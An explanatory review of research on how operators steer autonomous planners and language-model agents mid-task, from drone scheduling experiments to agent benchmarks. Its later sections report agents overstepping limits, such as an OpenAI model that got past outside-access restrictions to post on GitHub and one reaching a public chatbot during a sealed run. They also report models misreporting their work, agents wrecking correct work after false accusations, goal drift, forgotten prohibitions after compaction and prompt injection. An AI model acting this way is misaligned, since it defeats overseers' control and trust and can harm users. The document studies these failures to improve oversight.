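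Leaving the bonus in place could later reduce the drone's chance of finding the hiker. If the drone finds a clue that is three times as likely when the hiker is in A, the probability that he is there returns to 60%. The drone would then have a 48% chance of finding him if it turned back, as it would without the bonus, but the bonus makes it continue to B, where its chance is 32%.

The experiments described below tested control over the objective, explanations of beliefs and the review of plans. None tested the rows for the chance of a find or the breakpoint, so only the calculation supports including them.

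### Letting operators change a scheduler's objective

In a 2012 paper, *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues reported an experiment in which people could change a planner's objective during a mission. The 30 participants were students and researchers, and only one had military experience. Each supervised three simulated drones, one of them armed, and a boat. The vehicles searched for moving targets, tracked them, and destroyed hostile ones when the instructions allowed it.

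The planner's objective had five adjustable parts: covering new area, carrying out searches the operator had requested, tracking known targets, destroying hostile ones and saving fuel. Ten participants could select any combination with checkboxes, ten had radio buttons that allowed only one selection, and ten worked with a fixed objective. Selecting a part set its weight to 1, and deselecting it lowered the weight to 0.05, or to 0 for destroying targets. Everyone completed two 20-minute missions, one with constant instructions and one with new instructions every five minutes.

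The three groups did not differ significantly in the area they covered, the targets they found, tracked or destroyed, or how busy they were. But both groups with an adjustable objective were more accurate than the fixed group at reclassifying unknown targets when a message revealed which side the targets were on. Checkbox users also answered questions about the mission more accurately than radio-button users and the fixed group, though the difference from the fixed group was not quite significant (p = 0.057). At two points in the changing mission, checkbox users replied to messages faster than the fixed group, which suggests they had attention to spare.

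Better awareness didn't produce measurably better missions, though groups of ten are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Checkbox users still rated their performance and confidence highest, so an operator's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether her commands help. Clare and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier six-person experiment by Forest and colleagues. People liked having the most control over the weights, but an interface that gave them none produced the best plans, as measured by target value and mission time. The participants had also considered risk and distance, so their plans may not have been worse by their own standards.

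Radio-button users changed the objective an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for checkbox users, probably because they had to keep switching between aims they wanted to combine. They found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when searching was the top priority. But three of them destroyed a hostile target while the instructions forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If the interface made no difference, all three would fall in the same group about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence against radio buttons.

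This case is stronger evidence about approvals. The system could not fire without the operator's approval, so each of the three must have approved a forbidden launch. An approval step doesn't help much if the person has forgotten or overlooked the rule, and the same can happen with the approval prompts of language-model agents. Here, the rule appeared only in a chat message, but the software could have blocked the launch if it had entered the rule as a hard limit.

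All 30 participants also had a display that compared the current schedule with a proposed one. It showed how much area each schedule would cover and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks it included. Participants could add a task and see the resulting schedule before accepting it. Because every group had this display, the experiment can't show whether it helped. One checkbox user was still dissatisfied, writing, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things". Some insulin-pump users do something similar when they enter false meals into their pumps.

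### Explaining what an agent believes

An operator can judge a command better if she knows what the agent believes and why. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) presents sentence templates that software fills in from a robot's POMDP. The templates can include the robot's confidence in its assessment, what its sensors detected, how often a sensor fails, the likely result of an action, and how the action affects separate goals such as safety and speed. The rescue drone could use the same templates to report that there is a 60% chance the hiker is in A, or that its camera misses 20% of the people in the area it searches.

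In the experiment, a simulated robot scanned buildings and declared each one safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear before going in. Participants who entered a dangerous building without the gear had to restart the mission. The researchers recruited 220 people online and analysed the results of 202, who each played three missions. Some had a robot that was always right, while others had one with a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen. The table gives the results for the faulty robot.

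| Explanation | Missions completed | Correct decisions | Self-rated understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 71.9% | 3.66 |
| Readings from two sensors | 43.0% | 74.0% | 4.46 |
| Readings from three sensors | 93.7% | 87.0% | 5.71 |
| Confidence in the assessment | 97.0% | 91.9% | 5.51 |

The two sensors were the camera and a chemical detector. People could learn from the sensors' readings that the camera was unreliable, but not what to do when it found nothing. The third sensor was a microphone, which could pick up suspicious talk that revealed gunmen the camera had missed. With the reliable robot, none of the explanations significantly affected trust, understanding or performance.

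The gains are large, but Wang and colleagues added the two successful explanations in a second round, after the first round had shown little benefit. They therefore compared people recruited in different rounds. All 18 people they excluded for incomplete data had been in groups that received explanations. The researchers measured understanding only by asking participants whether they understood.

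That last limitation matters because people who saw only a confidence level felt they understood the robot, although they couldn't tell from the number how it worked. They could decide well when to wear the gear, but they couldn't have identified the camera as the problem. Similarly, an operator who sees "B: 86%" on the drone's screen can't tell that someone has entered the walker's report twice. The screen should let her open a list of the reports and sensor readings behind each probability, with the source and time of each.

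Wang and colleagues also cite a study of medical decisions in which people did better with percentages than with frequencies such as "2 out of 3", although they said they preferred words. The drone's screen could give the percentages and add a short sentence, such as "This makes finding the hiker less likely."

The experiment provides less evidence about explaining rewards. The two-sensor message mentioned that the gear would slow the participant down, but no group saw a reward explanation by itself. Participants were also deciding whether to follow a robot's advice, so the results don't show whether explanations help people give better commands.

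### Reviewing a plan for a swarm

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system, in which the operator must confirm the plan before any drone takes off. The operator speaks or draws on an image, and a language model converts this into a structured record of the task, target, priority, conditions and area. The model then writes a plan for three drones, which map the area, search for survivors and relay radio signals. The operator sees a plain-language summary and the code the drones will run, and can open the model's reasoning. If she rejects the plan, her correction becomes a high-priority constraint and the model plans again.

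Ten drone operators, from novices to experts, each used four methods in ten simulated disaster scenes, for a total of 400 trials. A mission failed if a drone hit an obstacle, entered a zone of high wind or broke the limits on radio distance.

| Method | Successful missions | Average time (seconds) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators write the code themselves | 87% | 1,295 | 71.2 |
| Language model without rescue knowledge or examples | 11% | 393 | 68.5 |
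| Full system, first plan flown without review | 62% | 387 | 42.8 |
| Full system with the operator's review | 94% | 463 | 28.3 |

Operator review raised the success rate by 32 percentage points, more than chance would plausibly explain. But half the failures without review involved wind zones, which appeared at random at least a minute into the mission. Ji and colleagues give the example of an operator who receives a weather alert and tells the system to avoid the north-west quadrant. Part of the gain therefore probably came from information that the operators had and the model lacked, and this can't be separated from the benefit of seeing the plan using the study's results.

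The 7-point advantage over hand-written code could easily be due to chance. Writing code is also an unusual way to direct drones in an emergency, so a map-based interface would have been a more useful comparison.

The paper reports the drop in workload from 71.2 to 28.3 as 42.9%, but it is 42.9 points, or 60%. The text also states that review raised workload from 28.3 to 42.8, while the paper's table has these figures the other way round. Until the researchers clarify which is correct, we can't tell from the study whether reviewing plans makes an operator's job easier or harder.

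### Attention as a limit on oversight

Every confirmation takes the operator's attention away from something else. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested a system for supervising several vehicles that prompted people to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They found that rapid replanning could raise workload and lower the performance of the whole system.

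*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes a follow-up in which 29 operators had a dial to set the interval between prompts, from 1 second to 6 minutes. Each operator completed three 15-minute sessions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions, and workload no longer differed between the three starting intervals.

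Operators found the fewest targets, and tracked them for the least time, when they started with a 30-second interval. They didn't open the planning screen significantly more often in those sessions, so extra reviewing doesn't explain the result. The interruptions themselves may have hurt performance, though the study didn't test this. Operators also tended to stay near the interval they started with, so designers shouldn't expect them to correct a bad default.

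This suggests that the drone's software should ask for confirmation only when a command would change the plan. If each click on B adds 5, the software can record the first three without interrupting and ask about the fourth. But the first three can still change the plan later. With a bonus of 15 in place, a fall in the probability of A from 60% to 59% is enough to send the drone to B, which lowers the chance of a find by 14 percentage points. The software should therefore also ask when new evidence makes an old command change the plan.

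The number of drones one operator can supervise depends on how often they need a decision and how long each decision takes. If each drone needs a decision every three minutes and the operator takes 20 seconds to make it, nine drones would take up all her time, but delays become serious well before that. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and exponentially distributed decision times, a request waits 25 seconds on average with five drones and 160 seconds with eight. Waymo has about one remote worker on duty for every 43 cars, which can work only if the cars rarely need help.

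The screen can also go out of date during a long wait. If the drone photographs the footprint while a bonus of 60 is waiting for approval, the expected loss rises from 16 to 57 percentage points. The software should repeat the comparison when the operator presses "confirm", and ask for confirmation again if the plan or the loss has changed.

Designers can also give the operator a narrower job. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator in which drones allocate themselves to possible casualties and send pictures that become clearer as they approach. The operator can identify a false alarm early, so the drone doesn't have to finish the trip. Hunt and colleagues expected this to improve results, but their demonstration paper gives no measurements.

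Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, propose including the operator's attention in the planning model. The state then includes who has the initiative, how the other party is likely to respond, and whether the task is going normally or recovering from a problem. The agent can plan when to ask, wait or act alone, considering how a question now will affect the operator's engagement later.

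Looking ahead could help the rescue drone decide which questions to ask. Suppose it faces two decisions, and the operator's answer would be worth 5 on the first and 20 on the second. Each question has a penalty of 1. She answers with probability 0.9 if the drone hasn't just interrupted her, and 0.6 if it has. Considered alone, the first question is worth asking because its expected value is 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5. But asking both is worth 3.5 + 0.6 × 20 − 1 = 14.5, while asking only the second is worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17.

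Shekhar and colleagues cover one person and one agent, and leave their proofs and experiments to a longer paper. Under their proposal, an agent that can predict when the operator is paying attention could learn to ask for approval when she is too tired to read the screen, if approval brings it more reward. Designers would have to check for this as they would for other attempts to steer commands.

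### Expiry, records and conflicting commands

None of these experiments varied when commands expired, what the system recorded or how it settled disagreements between operators. The following rules are recommendations based on how the planner uses each kind of command.

For every command, the software should store which operator gave it and when, her words and her reason, the quantity she changed, its old and new values, and when the change ends. It should also keep the two plans and the probabilities that she saw when she confirmed. Without those, an investigator can't tell whether she accepted a known loss or the screen misled her.

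| Type of command | What should end it | What to do when two operators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Withdrawal, if it proves false; the transition model already allows for its age | Combine both reports by Bayes' rule, if they are independent |
| Priority | A set time or event | Show both commands to both operators; the one responsible for that area or goal decides |
| Prohibition | Someone with the authority lifts it | Keep both; if no plan is left, report the conflict and fly home |

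A priority should expire, because the operator may forget it or hand over to somebody who doesn't know about it. For a prohibition, the software can only remind whoever set it to review it.

An end time can affect the plan. If the helicopter can use the landing site only until 15:00, the planner should account for that deadline, because reaching B later has no value. If the operator chose 15:00 only as a reminder to reconsider, the planner should ignore it. Otherwise the drone might rush to B to collect the bonus before it disappears.

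Operators usually don't have to choose between conflicting reports. If a second walker gives equally strong evidence for A, the reports cancel out and the probabilities return to 60% and 40%. Conflicting priorities are harder to resolve. Suppose one operator adds 20 to B for the helicopter, and another subtracts 20 because the noise would disturb a campsite there. The changes sum to 0, so the drone flies to A, as it would have without either command. That may be the right outcome, but each operator may think the software has ignored her and click again. If the software always follows the latest command, the drone could fly back and forth between the areas until its battery is too low to search either.

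## Steering language-model agents in mid-task

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads text, chooses an action such as running a program or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses again. Its information about the current task is in its context, the text it reads before each step. The context holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier output and the results from its tools.

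The rescue drone's software stores probabilities and rewards separately, so somebody has to decide which of them each command should change. A language-model agent does not have this separation. When an operator types "try area B", the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) adds the sentence to the context, and the agent's next action depends on the whole text. The sentence can change what the agent treats as true, what it pursues and what it treats as forbidden, and no log records which of these changed.

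Developers can detect two kinds of failure by running the agent with and without a command. If the agent does worse with the command, the command has wrongly changed its objective or its assumptions. If the agent behaves the same in both runs when the command should have changed its behavior, the command had no effect. Developers have to check for both, because an agent that is harder to mislead may also be harder to correct.

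### How far "belief" and "reward weight" still apply

The terms "belief" and "reward" can describe a language-model agent's behaviour if that behaviour changes the way a stored probability or weight would change it. An experiment could test this. Suppose a language model directs the rescue drone, and its context gives the starting probabilities, the detection rate of 0.8 and the reward of 100 for a find. In some runs, the context also includes the walker's report of someone in B. In others, it adds that a visit to B is worth 20 because a helicopter can land there. The tester varies the starting probability for A and records where the agent switches from B to A.

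An agent that treats the report as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 should choose A only when its starting probability for A is above 0.75. If it treats the report as a bonus of 20, that threshold should be 0.625. A threshold of 0.625 isn't enough to identify a reward, however, because an agent that treats the report as evidence from a less reliable witness could have the same one. The tester therefore doubles the reward for a find to 200. This doubles the value of both searches, so the threshold for evidence stays the same, while the threshold for the bonus falls to 0.56. An agent that treats the report as a ban on entering A should avoid A at any starting probability.

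The tester could also ask the agent to brief a second search team on where the hiker probably is. This briefing should change with the walker's report but not with the landing site. If the landing site changes it, a preference has affected what the agent presents as fact. Language models give varying answers to the same text, so each condition needs many runs.

The recent studies of language-model agents didn't run this experiment, but several of them bear on parts of it.

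### Plans built on a user's mistake

People often ask for help with their attempted solution instead of their actual problem, which programmers call the XY problem. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, turns this into a test. It adds a confident but wrong suggestion to each task in six existing benchmarks, for instance that a fault lies in an unrelated file. The task, tools and scoring stay the same, so any fall in the score measures the harm done by the suggestion. The table gives the scores without and with the suggestion on three of the benchmarks.

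| Model | Customer service (τ²-bench) | Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench) | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8 → 65.8 | 67.4 → 36.0 | 77.2 → 68.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.6 → 53.8 | 68.5 → 44.9 | 78.0 → 70.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4 → 67.2 | 67.4 → 53.9 | 79.8 → 71.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 → 79.2 | 67.9 → 61.7 | 90.0 → 75.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.1 → 68.8 | 76.5 → 58.0 | 80.5 → 64.0 |

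Scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Comparing the models on the terminal tasks is not quite fair, because each Gemini model wrote its own misleading suggestions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote those for Claude and GPT-5.5. On most benchmarks, the model that wrote the suggestions had seen the correct answer, so it may have misled the agents more skilfully than a mistaken user would.

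In customer service, the agents mostly did not believe the suggestions. Another language model judged that the Gemini models recognised the flaw in their written reasoning in 92.1% of runs on average. Yet in 23% to 34% of those runs, depending on the model, the agent never told the user. In software repair, the agents sometimes adopted the user's guess as their own hypothesis. Across the benchmarks, agents that went along with a bad suggestion most often accepted it without examining it.

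Tools helped the agents recover from misleading suggestions. When Wu and colleagues instructed the agents always to follow the suggestion, they still solved between 50.2% and 60.6% of the software repairs, because running the tests exposed the mistake. A general warning about the XY problem helped in some cases but not others. It cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's relative loss on terminal tasks from 46.7% to 18.3%, but the model's loss on software repair stayed at about 11%.

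In one condition, the researchers told the Gemini models which suggestion was wrong. The models then scored 11% to 14% higher on a set of expert exam questions than they had with no suggestion. Ruling out a wrong approach gives information about the answer, and the models used it. A change of belief should work this way, so the result is some evidence that "belief" is the right word.

Conversation itself can add to the pressure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models became more biased towards accepting statements as true when they received feedback in mid-task and a chance to reconsider. The bias rose by about 11 percentage points, both in models that reason at length before answering and in those that don't. The effect could be smaller in full agents, which also plan and use tools, because tools let an agent check what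 it has heard, as the software repairs showed. The paper therefore isn't justified in calling its result a lower bound for such agents.

### False accusations against finished work

A user can also be wrong about what the agent has already done. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, built 365 tasks in which the agent's work is correct and a later message blames the agent for a fault it didn't cause. The evidence that would settle the matter is in an outside system the agent can't reach. The agent has records that support its existing work, so it should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. To measure damage, the researchers replayed a fixed set of later events, such as 60 connections to a website, and counted the failures.

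Fourteen models ran in the same harness, Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's approved security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that the site needed the certificate for secure connections and that there was no replacement, but removed it anyway, and the secure site went down. Three other models kept the certificate and asked the provider to check.

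The stronger models often did damage after citing the evidence against doing so. Claude Opus 5 did this in 59% of its damaging runs. The weakest model, Qwen-3.5-9B, nearly always accepted the blame before acting on it. A language model classified how the agents had used the evidence, and its judgments matched those of human experts in 88.3% of the runs the experts checked.

A planner like the rescue drone's can't fail like this, because once its probabilities favour A, its plan follows from them. A language-model agent generates both its explanation of the evidence and its next action, and the two may not match. An operator who reads a sound explanation therefore can't be sure that a sound action will follow.

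The harness also affects how often agents damage work. Grok 4.5 did so in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode. Mao and colleagues tested remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 across four harnesses. A written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before the agent reversed verified work cut the rate of damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. A software gate that blocked irreversible actions when the recent transcript looked like a false confession cut it to 10.8%.

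Those effects are large, but every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that refused all corrections would have done no damage. The researchers say their design could be extended to justified accusations. Until someone does that, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better judgement and how much from a general tendency to reject corrections.

### Drift over long tasks

An agent's goal can also shift without an order to change. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured this goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the developer's standing text at the start of the context, gave the agent a goal such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails that argued for the opposite goal, profit, but never ordered a change. The drift score compares the agent's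 investments under this pressure with those in a run without it. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into shares that suit its goal without pressure and 60% with it, the drift is 0.2.

The experiment used four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the goal was stated plainly, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

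Some of the drift under the plain statement may have been a reasonable reading of it. A fund manager whose investors keep emailing objections learns something about what they want, and inverse reward design would also treat those emails as evidence. The drift score measures departure from a written sentence, which is a working objective. That departure distorts the mission objective only if the sentence stated the mission objective correctly.

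In a second experiment, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund met a target and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying shares that suited the original goal even after 64 rounds of trading, or more than 90,000 tokens (words and parts of words). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. In general, the agents were worse at selling the shares left over from the profit goal than at choosing new ones. The rescue drone's old bonus, which stays in force until somebody removes it, has a similar effect.

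Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by replacing the temporary phase with filler of the same length. Drift mostly fell to low levels, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that models tend to continue the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

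In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds under pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several kept pursuing the drifted goal or recovered only partly, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. An agent that takes over another's half-finished work can therefore adopt a changed objective that no operator gave it.

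The researchers also tested a deliberate change of goal. After the agents had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, so the new command failed to take effect. The set-up made this failure more likely than it would be in normal use, because the researchers changed the text at the top of the context without announcing it, whereas an operator's new command usually arrives as the latest message.

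A third set of runs simulated an emergency room, where the agent's goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Deaths among the sickest patients, and messages urging the agent to treat them first, put pressure on that goal. Most models kept to it. This earns a good drift score, but few hospitals would want an agent to behave this way, so an operator can't use the score to judge whether an agent serves its purpose.

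*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off over many turns, in rewriting tasks and in simulated customer conversations, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level. Drift can take another form in teams of agents. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents whose temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task, such as a checker that rejects answers that are already good enough. These rejections use up the team's time, though each looks careful by itself.

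### Instructions that don't survive a summary

Long tasks produce more text than a model can use well. Most agents deal with this by context compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) describes a process in which the agent pauses, a language model summarizes the context, and the agent continues with the summary in place of the original. Developers compact the context before it is full. Anthropic recommends doing so at about 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some work and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks, so an agent may compact its context many times in a long session.

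When an agent's context is compacted into a summary, the agent loses any command that the summary leaves out. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complies at first. After a compaction, the user asks it to continue, and it deletes ten emails without approval. A similar reported incident prompted the experiment. The full benchmark has 750 test cases for each compaction method and covers conversation, tool use and long research tasks.

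*Governance Decay* (2026) found the same with an organisation's rules. Agents reliably refused a forbidden action, such as emailing an outside lawyer, while the policy was in their context, but carried it out after compaction removed the policy. The study covered seven model families and four compaction methods.

Prohibitions seem especially likely to be lost when an agent's context is summarized. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real sessions between people and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. One likely reason is that summaries are meant to carry the task forward, and a ban that hasn't come up lately looks less relevant than the next feature. Ordinary benchmarks would miss this loss because they mostly score what the agent builds.

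If each summary keeps a given prohibition with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the prohibition has a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. A conventional planner does not lose a hard limit this way, because it stores the limit separately and checks every plan against it.

The obvious repair is to bring back that separate store. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes a component that picks out the user's constraints and keeps them outside the summary. This preserves their wording but doesn't ensure that the agent follows them. For actions that can't be undone, such as deleting mail, a permission check in the harness is stronger because it works even if the instruction is lost or the model doesn't follow it. Saving everything is not enough by itself, since *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that writing the full earlier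 context to a file did not consistently improve benchmark results over the default summary.

### Whose text counts as a command

The drone's camera might photograph a sign that reads "Search B first". A conventional planner processes the sign as camera data and can't treat it as an order, because orders arrive by another route. A language model receives the sign's text and the operator's text in the same context, so it has to determine from labels and wording which to obey.

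Developers have published rankings of whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, puts the company's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. Text from tools, files and web pages has no authority of its own. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models similarly distinguishes the company, the businesses that deploy Claude and the users, and treats instructions inside documents or search results as information rather than commands. In planning terms, these rules allow a web page to change an agent's beliefs but not its rewards or limits.

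When a web page contains text that reads like a command, the agent has to decide whether the writer has the authority to give it, even if everything on the page is true. The programmer Simon Willison worries most about the malicious version, prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in content it will read. Fact-checking doesn't protect against this, because an instruction such as "Send the report to this address" is neither true nor false.

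Models differ in how consistently they rank the system prompt above user messages. Menon and colleagues gave models a system prompt with a profit goal, then a user message asking for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. Following the system prompt in this test didn't predict resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B followed it more than any model except the two GPT models, but it drifted in several other tests.

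Many coding agents read a project's file of standing instructions. Such files are harder to rank than web pages because the user may have written them, inherited them or never opened them. When Mao and colleagues placed the false accusation in such project material, the agents accepted it and made the damaging change in 39.7% of runs. A harness could label each file with its author and the date of its last change, much as the drone's software should store who entered each report.

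### Sharing the plan with a person

Some systems show the user a plan before the agent acts on it. Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Microsoft released in 2025, writes a list of steps for a web task. The user can edit, add or delete steps, and can take over the browser and hand it back. The software also prompts the user for approval before actions that may be hard to undo. This is mixed-initiative planning, as in the TRAINS project, with a language model in place of the route planner. In Ji and colleagues' swarm experiment, a similar review step made a language model's plans succeed more often.

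An editable plan also gives a command a fixed place. An instruction like "Don't contact the supplier" is easy to lose in a long conversation, but at the top of a plan it stays visible to the user, who will notice if it disappears. The command constrains the agent only if the harness puts the plan back into the context after each compaction.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with its coding agent Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of uninterrupted work by the agent.

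These figures fit a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong. That works if the user is watching and the action can be undone. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so there was little to watch. But turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people will follow every step of a turn that long.

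The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93% of an agent's requests for permission. Willison argues that people who have to click "OK" every few steps stop protecting themselves. The 93% figure doesn't prove this, because the right approval rate depends on how many requests deserve a refusal. If 5% do, a perfectly attentive user would approve 95%. To measure attention, a researcher would have to plant some requests that the user ought to refuse and count how many the user approves.

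### OpenAI's scope failures in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) gives the clearest public account of an agent overriding an instruction. The agent was an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, it had to improve on a public benchmark, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions tell participants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got past restrictions on outside access and posted its work on GitHub.

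Both kinds of failure occurred in this case. The agent did not follow the instruction to use only Slack, and it adopted an aim that its operators had ruled out from a document that had no authority over it. The document gave correct advice for ordinary participants and was not an attack. According to OpenAI, earlier models had also tried to submit their results this way but gave up when they met the restrictions. They stayed within bounds because they did not persist, and a test that checked only what was published would have passed them.

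OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and several later records cite it. An operator can cancel a drone's bonus before the next flight, but nobody could undo this command's failure once the results were public.

The company paused internal access to the model after this and other incidents. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and trained this one to remember them better. It doesn't claim that forgetting caused the GitHub post. The company also added a monitor that reviews the whole session, because a series of steps can lead to a forbidden result even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

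OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that the ones they missed were all low in severity. It restored limited access, and said in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The account gives no counts, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it, so it is better evidence that the failures happened than that the repairs work.

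In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, partly because the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model also failed to report accurately what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes continued a project without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe.

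These commands and limits failed in tests before any customer had the model. Mint also distinguishes these failures from an incident on September 20, when a different OpenAI model reached a public chatbot during a training run without internet access. The company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later.

The same tests showed progress on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain told the Wall Street Journal it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Part of the difficulty is that an obstacle and a limit can look alike to an agent. A failed login may be a fault to work around or a deliberate restriction, and an agent that has only the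 text in front of it may have no way to tell which. The developer can reduce the guesswork by having the harness state, with each refusal, whether the cause is a fault or a prohibition and who can lift it.
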